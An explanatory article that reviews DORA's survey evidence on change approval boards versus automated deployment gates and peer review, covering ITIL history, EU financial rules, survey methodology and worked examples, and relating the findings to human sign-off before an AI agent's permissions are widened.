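# Change approval boards and automated deployment gates: the evidence, and what it implies for widening an AI agent's permissions

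## How change approval boards and automated gates work

In information technology, change management is the set of procedures an organisation uses to decide which changes to its running systems may go ahead, and when. A change can be new code, a different configuration value, a correction to stored data or a new access right. Organisations control changes because changes cause breakdowns. According to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how Google releases software, most of the company's incidents start with the release of a new program or configuration.

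Many organisations send software changes to a change advisory board (CAB), a committee outside the delivery team that reviews them before release. Others rely mostly on automated deployment gates, software checks that let a change proceed, hold it or reverse it based on tests and live measurements. The research programme DORA, which has studied software teams since 2014, found that approval from outside the team slowed delivery, and found no evidence that it made changes less likely to fail. Companies now also let AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, act on live systems. They have to decide whether DORA's findings are also a reason not to require human sign-off before giving an agent wider permissions.

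A hypothetical bank runs its payment service on ten servers. Each server can hold up to 20 open connections to a shared customer database, and at busy hours payments wait for a free connection. An engineer wants to raise the limit to 50 per server. The database, which another team runs, accepts 300 connections in total. The ten servers currently need at most 200, but under the new limit they could try to open 500, a fault the engineer has not noticed.

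### The route through the board

The engineer opens a ticket, called a "request for change", that gives the new value, the reason for it and how to undo it. The ticket gets a risk category, which determines who must approve the change and how much notice it needs. Stanford University IT's *Change Lead Times*, for example, requires ten business days' notice for very high risk changes, five for high and one for moderate, and sets no minimum below that. Changes in the top two categories go through the CAB.

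A setting on a payment service would probably be rated high. The ticket then waits for a meeting. HGTC, a technical college in South Carolina, holds its board meeting on Wednesdays and requires the board's approval for every change except emergencies. On that schedule, a ticket that the bank's engineer finished on a Thursday would wait six days for the meeting and three more for a Saturday night release window, so an edit that takes a minute would be delayed by nine days. A delay of that length is plausible, since Continuous Delivery (2010), the website of the software engineer Jez Humble, put the usual delay in many large organisations at "several days or more".

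The argument for waiting for a board's approval is that no single team knows everything a change might affect. Kasse Initiatives' *ITIL Change Management* (2005), a set of training slides, suggests a board of affected customers, user managers, developers, technical experts and service staff. The board should consider the effect on the customer's business, on capacity, reliability and security, and on other services that share the same infrastructure. The bank's database is part of such shared infrastructure, and the people who run it know about the limit of 300. If one of them sits on the board and reads the ticket closely, the fault never reaches a customer.

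DORA's guidance says boards are good at spreading news of a change, but warns that people so far from the work may not understand its implications. Brigham Young University's *Change Toolkit* lists incomplete or vague fields as the top reason its weekly board rejects requests. One university is weak evidence about banks, but this suggests that a board can spend much of its effort on the form. The release window can also hide faults, because it usually falls in quiet hours and, as Google points out, performance defects typically appear only under heavy load. The new setting could appear to work all weekend and fail on Monday morning.

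### The route through the pipeline

On the automated route, the engineer edits the same value in a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, puts configuration through the same safeguards as program code, according to its own comments to the US standards institute NIST (AWS, 2021), which reprint a 2020 article by AWS engineer Clare Liguori. Another member of the service's team must review and approve the edit, and the pipeline (the chain of automated steps that leads to production) blocks any unreviewed change. The reviewer checks whether the tests are sufficient, whether monitoring would reveal a fault, and whether the team can safely undo the change. Normally, no person approves it again after that.

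Software tests the change in isolation and then in copies of the live system. Amazon makes the last copy as close to production as it can. A canary release follows, in which a small part of the live service runs the change for a limited time while software monitors it for problems. At Amazon, that part typically serves at most ten percent of the requests in its region or zone. If errors or delays cross a set threshold, the pipeline restores the previous version (a rollback). Otherwise, it releases the change in progressively larger stages.

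Google illustrates the benefit with a release that fails 20% of the requests it handles. Sending it 5% of traffic instead of all traffic cuts the overall failure rate from 20% to 1% (0.20 × 0.05).

The bank's setting is a harder test for the pipeline. With *k* servers changed, the payment service can request 50*k* + 20(10 − *k*) = 200 + 30*k* connections. One changed server brings the total to 230, and the canary passes. The total exceeds the database's limit at the fourth server, when it reaches 320. At a busy hour, the database then refuses connections, and some customers' payments fail before the pipeline responds to an alarm and rolls the change back. A test copy with the same limit and a realistic load would have exposed the fault sooner. The reviewer might also have caught it, but works on the same team as the engineer and may well have the same gap in knowledge. The pipeline relies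 on measurements instead of the database team's knowledge, and it detects only problems that somebody thought to set an alarm for.

The automated route can be slow too. *Canary Release*, an article on the technique, describes rollouts that finish in minutes or hours, but Amazon's take longer. A typical pipeline there waits an hour or more after each canary stage, at least another 12 hours after the first regional wave, and two to four hours or more after each later wave. A change therefore takes four or five business days to reach every region, about as long as Stanford's notice period for a high-risk change. But Amazon's change is already running for some customers during those days, and each hour adds evidence about it, whereas the bank's change produces no evidence from live traffic while it waits for Wednesday.

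Waiting also affects batch size, which is the amount of change that goes out in one release. New changes can enter Amazon's pipeline behind earlier ones, so they do not collect into a large batch. Amazon does restrict releases to certain hours, mostly so that engineers are at work if something fails, but AWS acknowledges that overly narrow windows let changes pile up and make the next release riskier. This problem is worse when a board meets weekly and releases go out only on weekends.

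Amazon still requires senior approval only when a team wants to shorten the usual observation periods for an urgent fix. The team must first review the change, its urgency and its risk with the organisation's most experienced engineers.

### ITIL and the origin of the board

The CAB comes from ITIL, the Information Technology Infrastructure Library, a framework of management practices that the British government's Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency developed in the 1980s. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* cites a claim by Axelos, ITIL's owner at the time, that at least 90 percent of the Fortune 500 had adopted it. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from ITIL's owner, but ITIL's influence on how large companies handle change is undisputed.

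ITIL divides changes into three types. A standard change is routine, low-risk and authorised in advance. A normal change goes through request, assessment and approval. An emergency change is made quickly, with much of the paperwork done afterwards. Even older versions of ITIL allowed quick approval. Humble pointed out in 2010 that ITIL version 3 let board members approve electronically and did not require every member to approve every change, so an organisation that chose the approvers in advance could authorise a change in seconds. He wanted to keep the board to supervise the process, and he wanted organisations to use standard changes far more.

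ITIL 4 renamed change management "change enablement". The 2005 slides give the aim of change management as minimising the impact of incidents that changes cause, whereas AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* gives the aim as maximising the number of successful changes. ITIL 4 also introduced the "change authority", the person, group or system with the right to approve a given type of change. According to ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4*, this can be a delegated team, a peer reviewer, an automated pipeline or, for high-risk changes, business stakeholders.

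Karu (2023), a member of the team that revised the ITIL practices that year, complained that organisations had "sadly and wrongly" turned an advisory board into an approval board. That account seems too simple, because the 2005 slides already taught that the board "exists to approve changes" and called it the decision authority, so firms that gave it a veto were following their training. Karu also wrote that a single team can often handle its own change lightly or automatically, but that somebody has to coordinate the teams when a change affects others. The bank's connection limit is such a case.

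Organisations differ in how much authority they give the CAB. Metro State University's *Change Enablement* procedure, which follows the ITIL 4 model, describes the CAB as a source of expert advice on high-impact changes and favours peer review or automated testing for speed. BYU still calls its committee a Change Approval Board and gives it the final decision on medium- and high-risk changes. ITIL Version 5 has since launched with the ITIL 4 practice guides unchanged; ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* put their revision in the second half of 2026.

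### Segregation of duties

A bank may keep its change approval board because it believes the law requires one. That belief rests on segregation of duties, the principle that nobody may both make a change and approve it, so that no one person controls the whole process. Puppet and CircleCI report that many auditors and security professionals read rules such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on corporate accounts, as forbidding anyone who writes code to deploy it. Puppet and CircleCI argue that a firm can often satisfy the rules with automated deployment, approval by someone other than the author, and supporting controls such as access limits and good audit logs. DORA likewise holds that peer review meets the requirement if the team's development platform records who approved what.

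The European Union's technical rules for financial firms would cover the bank's new setting. They supplement the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which is unrelated to the research programme of the same abbreviation. Article 17 of the rules requires the functions that approve changes to be independent of the functions that request and implement them. It does not mention a board, but because it refers to functions rather than persons, a supervisor could reasonably doubt that two engineers on one team belong to separate functions. To be safe, a bank could appoint a reviewer from outside the team and still hold no meetings. The same article requires a procedure for aborting a change or recovering from a failed one, a task that automated rollback handles well.

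### The four DORA measures

*DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) gives the current definitions of DORA's four original measures of software delivery. Lead time is the time from committing a change to version control to having it run in production. Deployment frequency is the number of deployments in a period. Change failure rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, usually a rollback or a quick fix. Restore time is the time it takes to recover from such a failure.

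Suppose two teams at the bank each make 40 changes in four weeks, and two of each team's changes are faulty. Team A releases each change separately. Team B waits for a weekly board and releases ten changes at a time, and its two faulty changes go out in different weeks.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 1 day | 9 days |
| Deployment frequency | 40 in four weeks | 4 in four weeks |
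| Change failure rate | 2 of 40 = 5% | 2 of 4 = 50% |
| Average restore time | 30 minutes | 4 hours |

Both teams made the same number of mistakes. Team B's failure rate is ten times higher because the rate is calculated per deployment, and Team B puts ten changes into each one. Its recovery takes longer because it has to search all ten for the cause. A board that pushes a team towards larger releases can therefore raise the change failure rate even if no more faults reach production.

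DORA has also changed its measures. According to *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026), restore time once included failures with outside causes, such as a data-centre outage. Since 2023 it has covered only failures that follow a change. In 2024 DORA added a fifth measure, the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs.

### Who approves, and what the approval covers

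Arguments about boards tend to confuse three ways of approving a change. In external approval, a CAB or a senior manager outside the team that made the change approves it. In peer review, another member of that team does. With no human approval, a test result or a standing rule lets the change through without anyone examining it. Amazon's pipeline is heavily automated but still uses peer review. DORA's finding is about external approval, and DORA recommends combining peer review with automated checks, so neither supports removing peer review too.

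One organisation can require approval at one stage and not at another. At Stanford, the CAB must approve the template for a class of standard changes, but individual changes that follow the template need no further approval.

The same split appears with AI agents. Suppose the bank has an agent that looks after its servers. When the agent proposes setting the connection limit on one server to 50, the software prompts an engineer to allow or refuse the change. This approval prompt covers one action, which the engineer can inspect. If the bank instead lets the agent change any connection setting on the payment servers without asking, the agent has a standing permission, and the decision to grant it is a permission widening. Whoever makes that decision has no particular action to inspect and has to judge how the agent will behave in situations that have not yet come up.

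Delay is also less of a problem for widening an agent's permissions than for approving its individual actions. An agent may run into dozens of approval prompts in a day, and a nine-day wait for each would make it useless, whereas widening a permission requires that wait only once.

The European Union's rules for financial firms treat access rights separately from other changes. Article 21 requires firms to grant access rights on the principle of least privilege, which means no more access than the task requires, and to withdraw them without undue delay when they are no longer needed. Firms must also update access rights at least once a year, and at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions.

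## The State of DevOps surveys and Accelerate, 2014 to 2019

DORA's finding about external approval comes from surveys in which people who build and run software described their own workplaces. The surveys began at Puppet Labs, which sold server management tools and promoted DevOps, a movement to get developers and operations staff working more closely together. In late 2013 Nicole Forsgren, a business-school professor, began working on them with Jez Humble and the author Gene Kim.

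Three publications give the results on approval: a 2014 report, the 2018 book *Accelerate* and a 2019 report. All three associate external approval with slower delivery. Their wording differs on whether it makes systems more stable, and the 2019 report contradicts itself on this in one place.

### Who answered, and what the researchers asked

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) drew on a December 2013 survey with more than 9,200 respondents in 110 countries. About 83% were practitioners such as engineers and administrators, and the rest were managers or executives. A third worked for technology or web software companies and 7% in banking and finance. One in six belonged to a dedicated DevOps department, so the sample probably leaned towards supporters of DevOps.

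*Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, draws on four years of these surveys, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. Respondents gave their own estimates for the main application or service they worked on. For both lead time and restore time, they chose one of six ranges, from less than an hour to more than six months. They also estimated how often their organisation deployed and what percentage of changes degraded the service or needed a repair.

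The researchers distinguished four approval arrangements, according to *Chapter 7*, a set of online reading notes on the book's chapter about management. In the first, an external body, such as a manager or a CAB, approves every production change. In the second, it approves only high-risk changes. In the third, the team relies on peer review, and in the fourth, there is no approval process.

The results on approval in DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) are based on that year's survey of almost 1,000 people. The report cites more than 31,000 responses over six years, but its measures of approval were new in 2019.

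The two new measures were "constructs". A construct is something, such as job satisfaction, that researchers cannot observe directly and instead estimate from answers to related questions. The first was a heavyweight change process, a formal process in which an external body such as a CAB or a senior manager has to approve significant changes. The second was a clear change process, in which team members know every step from "submitted" to "accepted" for the changes they usually make, and are confident of getting through those steps in good time.

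A change process can be both formal and clear. Stanford's is formal, with published notice periods and a board for the riskier categories, and it may also be clear to the people who use it. Because DORA treated formality and clarity as separate constructs, it could ask whether the trouble lies in needing outside permission or in not knowing how to get it.

### External approval and slower delivery

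The 2014 report lists peer-reviewed change approval first among its top five predictors of "IT performance", a score built from deployment frequency, lead time and restore time. Teams that needed external approval to deploy scored lower, and teams that held themselves accountable through peer review scored higher. Puppet Labs described the effect of external boards on throughput (deployment frequency and lead time) as "big" but did not give its size.

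Humble's own summary, Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is Here!* (2014), more explicitly compares external approval with peer-based code review. He wrote that external approval significantly affects throughput "while doing almost nothing to improve stability". The 2014 result therefore compares two kinds of approval.

*Accelerate* also includes teams with no approval at all:

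| Approval arrangement | Software delivery performance |
|---|---|
| An external body approves all production changes | Lower |
| An external body approves only high-risk changes | No significant correlation |
| Peer review | Higher |
| No approval process | Higher |

Forsgren and colleagues report that teams that used peer review or had no approval process achieved higher performance. They report these two groups together, so the finding doesn't show whether peer review does any better than no approval process. They call external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Accelerate Quotes*.

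Their recommendation, as quoted by Harness, a company that sells deployment software, was to keep approval but use a lightweight process based on peer review, for example through pair programming, in which two people write the code together. The preference for peer review over no review must have a basis other than this comparison. One obvious reason is segregation of duties, which a team without any approval process cannot satisfy.

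The null result for high-risk changes deserves the most attention of the four because requiring outside approval only for those changes is the closest arrangement to requiring a person's sign-off before an AI agent gets wider permissions. Both reserve outside approval for a few decisions with serious consequences. The surveys detected no difference in delivery performance between teams that worked this way and others, so the worse performance that Forsgren and colleagues found applies to sending every change through an outside body. The null result concerns delivery performance in general, and the book's separate result on failed changes concerns external approval, so neither shows that reviewing risky changes prevented failures.

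It may also explain an apparent contradiction within the book. In the first chapter, Forsgren and colleagues list having a CAB among the factors that did not predict performance, yet in a later chapter they find external approval harmful. A company can have a CAB that examines only a handful of high-risk changes a month, or one that only advises. If many of the boards in the sample were like that, having a board would predict little, while having to send it every change would still predict slow delivery.

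The 2019 report is harder to reconcile with the null result in *Accelerate*, where requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no difference. In 2019, DORA found that a heavyweight process, defined as one that requires external approval "for significant changes", had a negative effect on software delivery performance. The two categories may not match, since an organisation could count most of its changes as significant, and some respondents with a heavyweight process presumably had to seek approval for everything. Still, the view that outside approval does no harm if an organisation keeps it for important changes has support from the book but not from the later report.

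The 2019 report also contains the best-known number on the subject. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation had a heavyweight process. DORA had used a statistical method to sort respondents with similar answers into four groups. The typical low performer deployed between once a month and once every six months, had a lead time of one to six months, took between a week and a month to restore service, and saw 46% to 60% of changes fail. Because all four measures together define the group, the figure does not mean that boards multiply failures by 2.6.

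Low performers made up 12% of respondents in 2019. If half of all respondents had a heavyweight process, about 17% of that half were low performers, against about 7% of the others. If heavyweight processes were rarer, the share of low performers among respondents who had one would be higher, but at most about 31% (2.6 × 12%). So however common heavyweight processes were, most respondents who had one were not low performers.

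DORA's elite group deployed several times a day, with lead times under a day, and people who described their change process as clear were 1.8 times as likely as others to belong to it. DORA also linked clarity to less burnout. The 1.8 figure can't be compared directly with the earlier figure, which concerns the bottom group. An organisation that has to keep a board, perhaps because its auditors insist on one, can probably still gain something by explaining the board's rules and sticking to them.

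Peer review also takes time, and may slow delivery. The typical lead time of DORA's fastest group rose from under an hour in 2018 to between an hour and a day in 2019. DORA speculated that this might reflect a trend towards heavier code review and approval processes.

### Failed changes and restore time

Supporters of boards could accept every result about speed and reply that the delay buys safety. On this point the exact wordings matter:

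| | Puppet Labs, 2014 | Forsgren and colleagues, 2018 | DORA, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | "a big negative impact on throughput" | "negatively correlated with lead time, deployment frequency" | "a negative impact on software delivery performance" |
| Restore time | "no impact" | "negatively correlated" | No separate result |
| Failed changes | "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes" | "no correlation with change fail rate" | "no evidence" that formal approval goes with lower rates |

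The first disagreement is over restore time. The 2014 survey found that external approval made no difference to how quickly teams recovered from a failure, which the researchers called surprising. *Accelerate* linked external approval to slower recovery. The book draws on three further years of surveys, so later data or a different analysis may explain the difference. External approval could plausibly slow recovery, because a repair is itself a change and the outage lasts longer if the repair has to wait for outside permission. ITIL's emergency procedure is meant to prevent that delay, but it may work well in only some organisations. The safest conclusion from the two results is that external approval did not speed up recovery and may have slowed it.

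Forsgren and colleagues evidently use "negatively correlated" to mean that external approval goes with worse results on each measure. Read literally, a negative correlation between external approval and lead time would mean that teams with external approval deliver faster, because lead time is a length of time. But the book adds almost immediately that such approval "certainly slows things down".

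A similar looseness may explain a puzzling sentence in the 2019 report, where DORA says its earlier research found that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Read literally, this means that organisations with heavier approval had fewer failed changes, which favours boards. In the next paragraph, DORA reports that it looked for this relationship in the new data, found no evidence of it, and considers that consistent with earlier research.

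Both sentences cite the 2014 report, which found a negligible effect on failed changes. The first sentence misreports that finding on either reading of "negatively correlated". Read literally, the phrase favours boards. If it again just means "worse", the sentence describes a harmful effect that the report did not find. The following paragraph is the one to rely on because it describes the 2014 result correctly.

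According to the summary at the front of the 2019 report, heavyweight approval processes "negatively impact speed and stability". The results on failed changes are weaker, because finding no evidence that boards reduce failures is not the same as finding that boards make systems less stable. The stronger claim needs other support, which most likely comes from DORA's argument about batch size.

Another result from 2014 makes the null finding less damaging to boards than it sounds. The researchers had meant to include the change failure rate in their score for IT performance, but dropped it because it did not correlate significantly with the other three measures. They then found that no specific practice correlated strongly with the failure rate, although version control and automated testing were associated with shorter lead times, and version control and monitoring with faster recovery. In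 that survey, the automated checks that DORA prefers therefore had no better record on failures than boards did. The case against boards was that they took a great deal of time for no visible gain.

### Larger batches and more failures

The 2019 report also explains how approval could cause the failures it is supposed to prevent. More approvals slow releases, so teams release larger batches less often. Larger releases disturb the production system more, which raises the risk that something breaks. DORA tested this hypothesis and reported that its data supported it.

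Batch size is hard to measure in software because changes have no common unit. Forsgren and colleagues had therefore used deployment frequency as a proxy, reasoning that a team that deploys half as often puts about twice as much into each deployment. DORA probably did the same in 2019. If so, the data showed that organisations with heavier approval deployed less often, and that less frequent deployment was associated with more failures. The report's discussion of the hypothesis does not give the strength of either link.

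Organisations often respond to a bad release by adding approvals, and DORA's analysis suggests that this "will make things worse". DORA's current guidance calls the result a vicious cycle, because the failures that follow lead to still more approvals. This mechanism is plausible. But if organisations add approvals after failures, heavy approval and frequent failure would appear together in a survey even if the approvals did no harm. A survey taken at one moment cannot easily distinguish the two explanations.

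The batch-size result is also somewhat at odds with the earlier null results. If approval leads to larger batches and larger batches fail more often, then organisations with external approval should have higher failure rates overall. But in 2014 and 2018 the researchers found practically no relationship between the two. The batch effect may be real but small, or the boards may catch enough faults to roughly offset the harm from larger releases.

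A large benefit could disappear in this way. Suppose that each change has a 5% chance of containing a fault, independently of the others, and that a release fails if any change in it is faulty. If a team releases every change separately, 5% of its releases fail. If a board makes the team release ten changes at a time and catches no faults, the share of releases that fail rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To bring that share back to 5%, the board would have to catch about nine in ten faults, cutting the chance of a fault in each change to about 0.5%.

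If survey respondents counted whole releases, the team with the board and the team without it would then report the same failure rate. Yet out of every 1,000 changes, about 50 faults would reach customers without the board and about five with it. None of the three publications contains evidence that a real board catches anything like nine faults in ten, which seems far-fetched for a committee that reads tickets once a week. A board that caught a third of the faults would still leave the team with a higher failure rate than before, about 29%. The calculation mainly shows that a null result on the change failure rate is consistent with several accounts of what boards do, including some in which their reviews are useful and the weekly schedule causes the harm.

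That distinction affects what an organisation should do. It should abolish the review if the review is worthless, but if the trouble comes from the queue, a faster review by the same people might keep the benefit and remove most of the delay. The quick electronic approval that Humble described in 2010 is a version of this faster review. DORA's constructs do not separate the two explanations, because what it calls a heavyweight process includes both the outside approver and, in practice, the wait.

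### What DORA recommends

DORA advises organisations to move away from external approval and have another member of the team approve each change during development, either through code review before the change is merged into the main codebase or through pair programming. Automated tests and monitoring then check for faults the reviewer missed. DORA also suggests automatic limits that apply even to approved changes. A team might, for instance, block any change that would raise its computing or storage costs above a set amount.

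In its current guidance, DORA warns against treating all changes alike, because people who have to review everything cannot concentrate on the dangerous changes. It recommends continuous analysis to pick out high-risk changes early so that they can receive additional scrutiny. It does not specify who should provide that scrutiny, so a specialist from another team could do it. The null result in *Accelerate* is compatible with this recommendation but does little to support it. The better argument for it is that attention is limited and some mistakes do far more harm than others.

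DORA still describes the board's role in this scheme as vital. It says the board should make sure that teams know about each other's changes and coordinate where necessary, help teams improve their delivery process, and take part in business decisions that need agreement at a higher level, such as whether to launch a product early and accept more risk. In DORA's view, a board cannot approve every change once teams release continuously, so its members should spend their time on these higher-level decisions.

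The hypothetical bank, whose engineer overlooked the limit of 300 database connections, would benefit from the board's coordinating role rather than its veto. The database team needs to hear about the new setting before it goes live, and it could then object without the whole board having a veto over every edit. Whether notification works as well as a veto depends on whether the database team reads the notices. DORA's surveys did not compare notification with a veto.

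To track progress, the guidance also suggests that an organisation record what share of its low-, medium- and high-risk changes need manual approval, and how long changes wait for people outside the team. As local reviewers take over approval, it should measure how long changes wait for them too. DORA wants the ordinary process to become fast and reliable enough for teams to use in emergencies, so that they don't need a separate emergency process.

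The strength of the evidence for these recommendations varies. The surveys fairly consistently support peer review over external approval, at least for speed. The support for clear procedures comes from a single year's survey. The new role for the board is a proposal about how to use the members' time. DORA describes large improvements in throughput and stability within months at organisations where practitioners and leaders changed the process together, but this is a consultant's experience of its own clients, without a comparison group.

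### No sign of a new test since 2019

DORA's surveys continued after 2019, but there is little sign that they tested the finding on approval again. As of June 2026, DORA's guidance on change approval still cited only the 2019 report for the finding, and DORA would probably have cited a later survey there if one had confirmed it. DORA also maintains a Core Model, which summarizes the findings it considers most firmly established, but it deliberately lets the model lag behind its research, so the model can't take the place of a new test.

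The programme's attention has meanwhile moved to AI. Its three 2025 publications all dealt with AI-assisted software development, which raised throughput but often reduced stability, according to Harvey (2025) in *DORA 2025*. In December 2025, DORA (2025) was still telling people to wait for the 2026 survey. The following September, Circei (2026) reported in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* that DORA had cancelled both the annual survey and the 2026 report in favour of qualitative and observational research. Circei runs a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, and so has a commercial interest in the gap the survey leaves.

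The newest DORA data on approval boards appear to be answers that fewer than 1,000 people gave in 2019, before AI agents were changing live systems.

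## What the DORA surveys can and cannot show

Critics of the DORA surveys mostly attack the research programme as a whole and say little about approval boards. Keunwoo Lee, a software engineer, wrote in *A review of Accelerate* that the book's claim to have scientifically validated a set of superior practices "seems questionable", but he still thought most of its high-level recommendations were fine. Replacing approval boards with peer review may likewise be good advice even if the surveys don't prove it.

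DORA found that external approval slows delivery and doesn't reduce failures. A company can check the first claim against its own delivery dates. It has no record of the failures its board prevented, so it depends more on outside evidence for the second claim, which the surveys support much less strongly.

### Estimates from memory

Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, has asked hundreds of people for data about their software work and found that most have none. He suspects that most people who answered the Puppet Labs surveys had no data either and guessed their answers.

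Forsgren and Humble defended survey data against this kind of objection in a 2016 article for TechBeacon. They wrote that any data can be bad, including data from machines. When they asked for a show of hands at a conference, more people had seen bad data in system logs than in surveys. They also used statistical tests to check that each survey question measured what they intended. The show of hands is weak evidence, but it is hard to dispute their practical point that nobody was going to get deployment logs from thousands of companies.

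In *DevOps Metrics*, a later defence of the surveys, Forsgren and Kersten accept that surveys lack precision and that researchers should not rely on people for detailed figures. But people can generally say whether they deploy on demand, weekly, monthly, quarterly or yearly, so the surveys offered widely spaced answers.

Asking engineers works well for deployment frequency and fairly well for lead time. An engineer whose team releases every second Thursday knows how often it releases. Asking works less well for the change failure rate, because the engineer has to remember how many changes went out and how many later needed repair, including repairs other people made at night. Forsgren and Kersten also advise against surveying managers and executives, who tend to overestimate how advanced their organisations are, but about a fifth of DORA's 2019 respondents were managers or top executives.

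### Recruitment through DevOps networks

DORA has no list of everyone who works in software, so it can't draw a random sample. In 2019 it promoted the survey through email lists and social media and asked people to pass it on, a method called snowball sampling. It tried to start with a varied group by using its sponsors' contact lists as well as its own. It acknowledged that the sample was probably limited to organisations and teams that already knew about DevOps.

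Puppet Labs had made a similar concession in 2014, but was confident in its sample because it was large and included many job titles, regions and company sizes. The sample was less varied in its use of DevOps, since 57% of respondents said they had adopted DevOps practices or were doing so. The software author Martin Fowler, a friend and colleague of Humble's, praised the research highly in his foreword to the book, but wondered how well the sample reflected the industry (Fowler, 2018, *My Foreword to Accelerate*).

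The DORA sample may include too many bad approval boards, or too many people who think their board is bad. An operations manager at an insurance company who is content with its board and has never heard of DevOps would probably not have seen the survey. An engineer who works under a board and reads DevOps mailing lists is more likely to have seen it, and may well be trying to get rid of the board.

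DORA also gave its 2019 results a 3% margin of error. The usual formula gives about that for 1,000 people picked at random: 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) ≈ 3.1 percentage points. But the formula covers only chance variation in random samples, and DORA didn't pick its respondents at random. The margin therefore doesn't measure how far the sample differs from the industry.

Comparisons within such a sample can still be informative. If people with approval boards report longer lead times than people without them, the difference may be real even though neither group is typical.

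### One person describes both the board and the results

Another problem is what survey researchers call common method variance, which can arise whenever the same person describes both a supposed cause and its effect in the same questionnaire. Junade Ali, who has run his own polls of software engineers, illustrated the problem on HackerNoon with two survey questions, one asking whether colleagues eat lots of greens and the other whether they work out a lot. People who feel good about their workplace will tend to answer yes to both, so the answers will be correlated even if eating greens has no effect on exercise.

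In slides from 2016, Forsgren lists a check for common method variance, along with checks on late responders and on people who quit the survey partway. A check for common method variance can expose a strong shared influence on the answers but may miss a modest one.

The wording of the questions adds another difficulty. DORA's *Survey Questions* for 2019 include six statements on approval, and respondents rated how far they agreed with each. Three concern formality: whether the organisation has a formal approval process, whether a senior manager must approve all significant changes, and whether an external body must approve production changes. The other three concern clarity, the last being whether respondents feel confident of getting their changes approved in good time.

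Agreeing with that last statement is almost the same as reporting a short lead time, so part of the link between a clear process and fast delivery may be circular. The statement about a formal process is also so broad that an engineer at a company like Amazon, with mandatory peer review and a strict pipeline, could reasonably agree with it.

Two of the three statements on formality also have a different scope from the questions on results. One refers to "my organization", and the statement on senior managers refers to "all significant changes", whereas respondents gave failure rates and lead times for the main application they worked on. At a large bank, the board might review changes to the payment system but not to the staff canteen's website. A respondent who works on the website could then truthfully report a formal process and a low failure rate, even though the process didn't cover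 the website. Mismatches like this usually make a real relationship look weaker, whether it is positive or negative.

Ali's objection applies to the findings on both delays and failures. Unhappy respondents might have exaggerated how heavy their approval process was, how long the delays were and how often changes failed. That would make boards appear to cause more delay than they do, and it could also hide a real reduction in failures.

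### Data that outsiders cannot check

Ali's other main complaint is that DORA doesn't publish its raw data. He compares DORA with members of the British Polling Council, an association of polling organisations, who must release full tables and the questions asked within two working days of publishing a result. He also points out that Puppet and Google Cloud, which have both published the reports, have a commercial interest in frequent deployment. Jones had not seen the data or the questions behind the 2015 survey. He also asked why the researchers had sorted respondents into three performance groups rather than four or five, since they had written only that three "emerged".

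The researchers have partly answered these complaints. Forsgren and Humble said they designed the study for academic peer review as well as marketing reports. Fowler was persuaded in 2014 only after Forsgren explained the analysis to him on the phone, and he thought the reports' lack of such an explanation "greatly undermined their credibility". He and others who had heard the explanation pressed the researchers to publish their methods, which they did in *Accelerate*. DORA has since put its questions online, and its 2019 report describes how it chose the number of groups.

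On approval boards, DORA says it found "no evidence" of lower failure rates. That could be because respondents with and without a heavyweight process gave nearly identical answers, or because there were too few answers to tell the two groups apart. A table of the answers on failure rate, split by whether the respondent worked under a heavyweight process, would help readers see which.

### From correlation to cause

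Forsgren's 2016 slides allow a researcher to go beyond correlation if a study follows the same subjects over time, assigns them to groups at random, or tests predictions from an existing theory. The DORA surveys met only the last condition. Where an analysis did not test such predictions, Forsgren wrote, the researchers reported plain correlations. An endorsement printed at the front of *Accelerate* goes further than Forsgren did, crediting her and her colleagues with proving a causal link as well as a correlation.

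Starting from a theory protects against searching through hundreds of correlations and inventing a story for whichever ones turn up, but it doesn't rule out other explanations for a correlation the theory predicted. For example, teams with approval boards could be slower because the boards slow them down, or because companies with old, tangled systems are slow anyway and also tend to have boards.

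Marmorstein (2019), in *Software Development and the False Promise of Science*, makes this objection about a different practice, challenging the book's finding that continuous delivery, which means keeping software ready for release at all times, goes with better results. The practice may be fashionable and attract better developers, or the companies that adopt it may also do something else that nobody measured. Researchers can adjust only for the causes they think of and can measure.

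DORA did adjust for some other factors that might affect performance. In 2019 it found that respondents' experience had no effect, and neither did industry, except in retail. Organisations with 5,000 or more employees performed worse, which DORA attributed mainly to heavyweight processes and to tightly coupled systems, in which a change to one part forces changes elsewhere. But if large companies have both, it is hard to tell from a survey how much delay comes from the board and how much from the systems. The report's methods section doesn't say how strong the link between approval and performance is after the adjustment for size.

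That link was also among the statistically weaker ones in the 2019 model. For most links, DORA reported a probability below one in a thousand that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. For the link between change approvals and delivery performance, it reported only a probability below one in twenty. DORA has said it explores more than a hundred links for each report. If none of a hundred links were real, about five would still pass the one-in-twenty test. The link to slower delivery is unlikely to be a chance result, because the researchers had already found it in 2014 and again in *Accelerate*.

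An experiment would avoid most of these problems, but DORA argues that companies won't sacrifice profits to serve as control groups. Marmorstein estimates that 20 teams of five professional developers would cost about a million dollars a month.

### Boards that follow failures

The most important objection is that failures may lead organisations to set up boards, since by DORA's own account they often add approvals after a bad release. In a made-up example of 200 organisations, half run fragile systems, where 12% of changes fail without a board, and half run sturdy ones, where 4% do. After some bad outages, 80 of the fragile organisations and 20 of the sturdy ones set up boards, and every board halves the failure rate. The average failure rate would then be 5.2% with boards and 5.6% without, so a survey comparing the two groups would hide most of the boards' benefit.

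| | With a board | Without a board |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile systems | 80 organisations, 6% fail | 20 organisations, 12% fail |
| Sturdy systems | 20 organisations, 2% fail | 80 organisations, 4% fail |
| Average failure rate | 5.2% | 5.6% |

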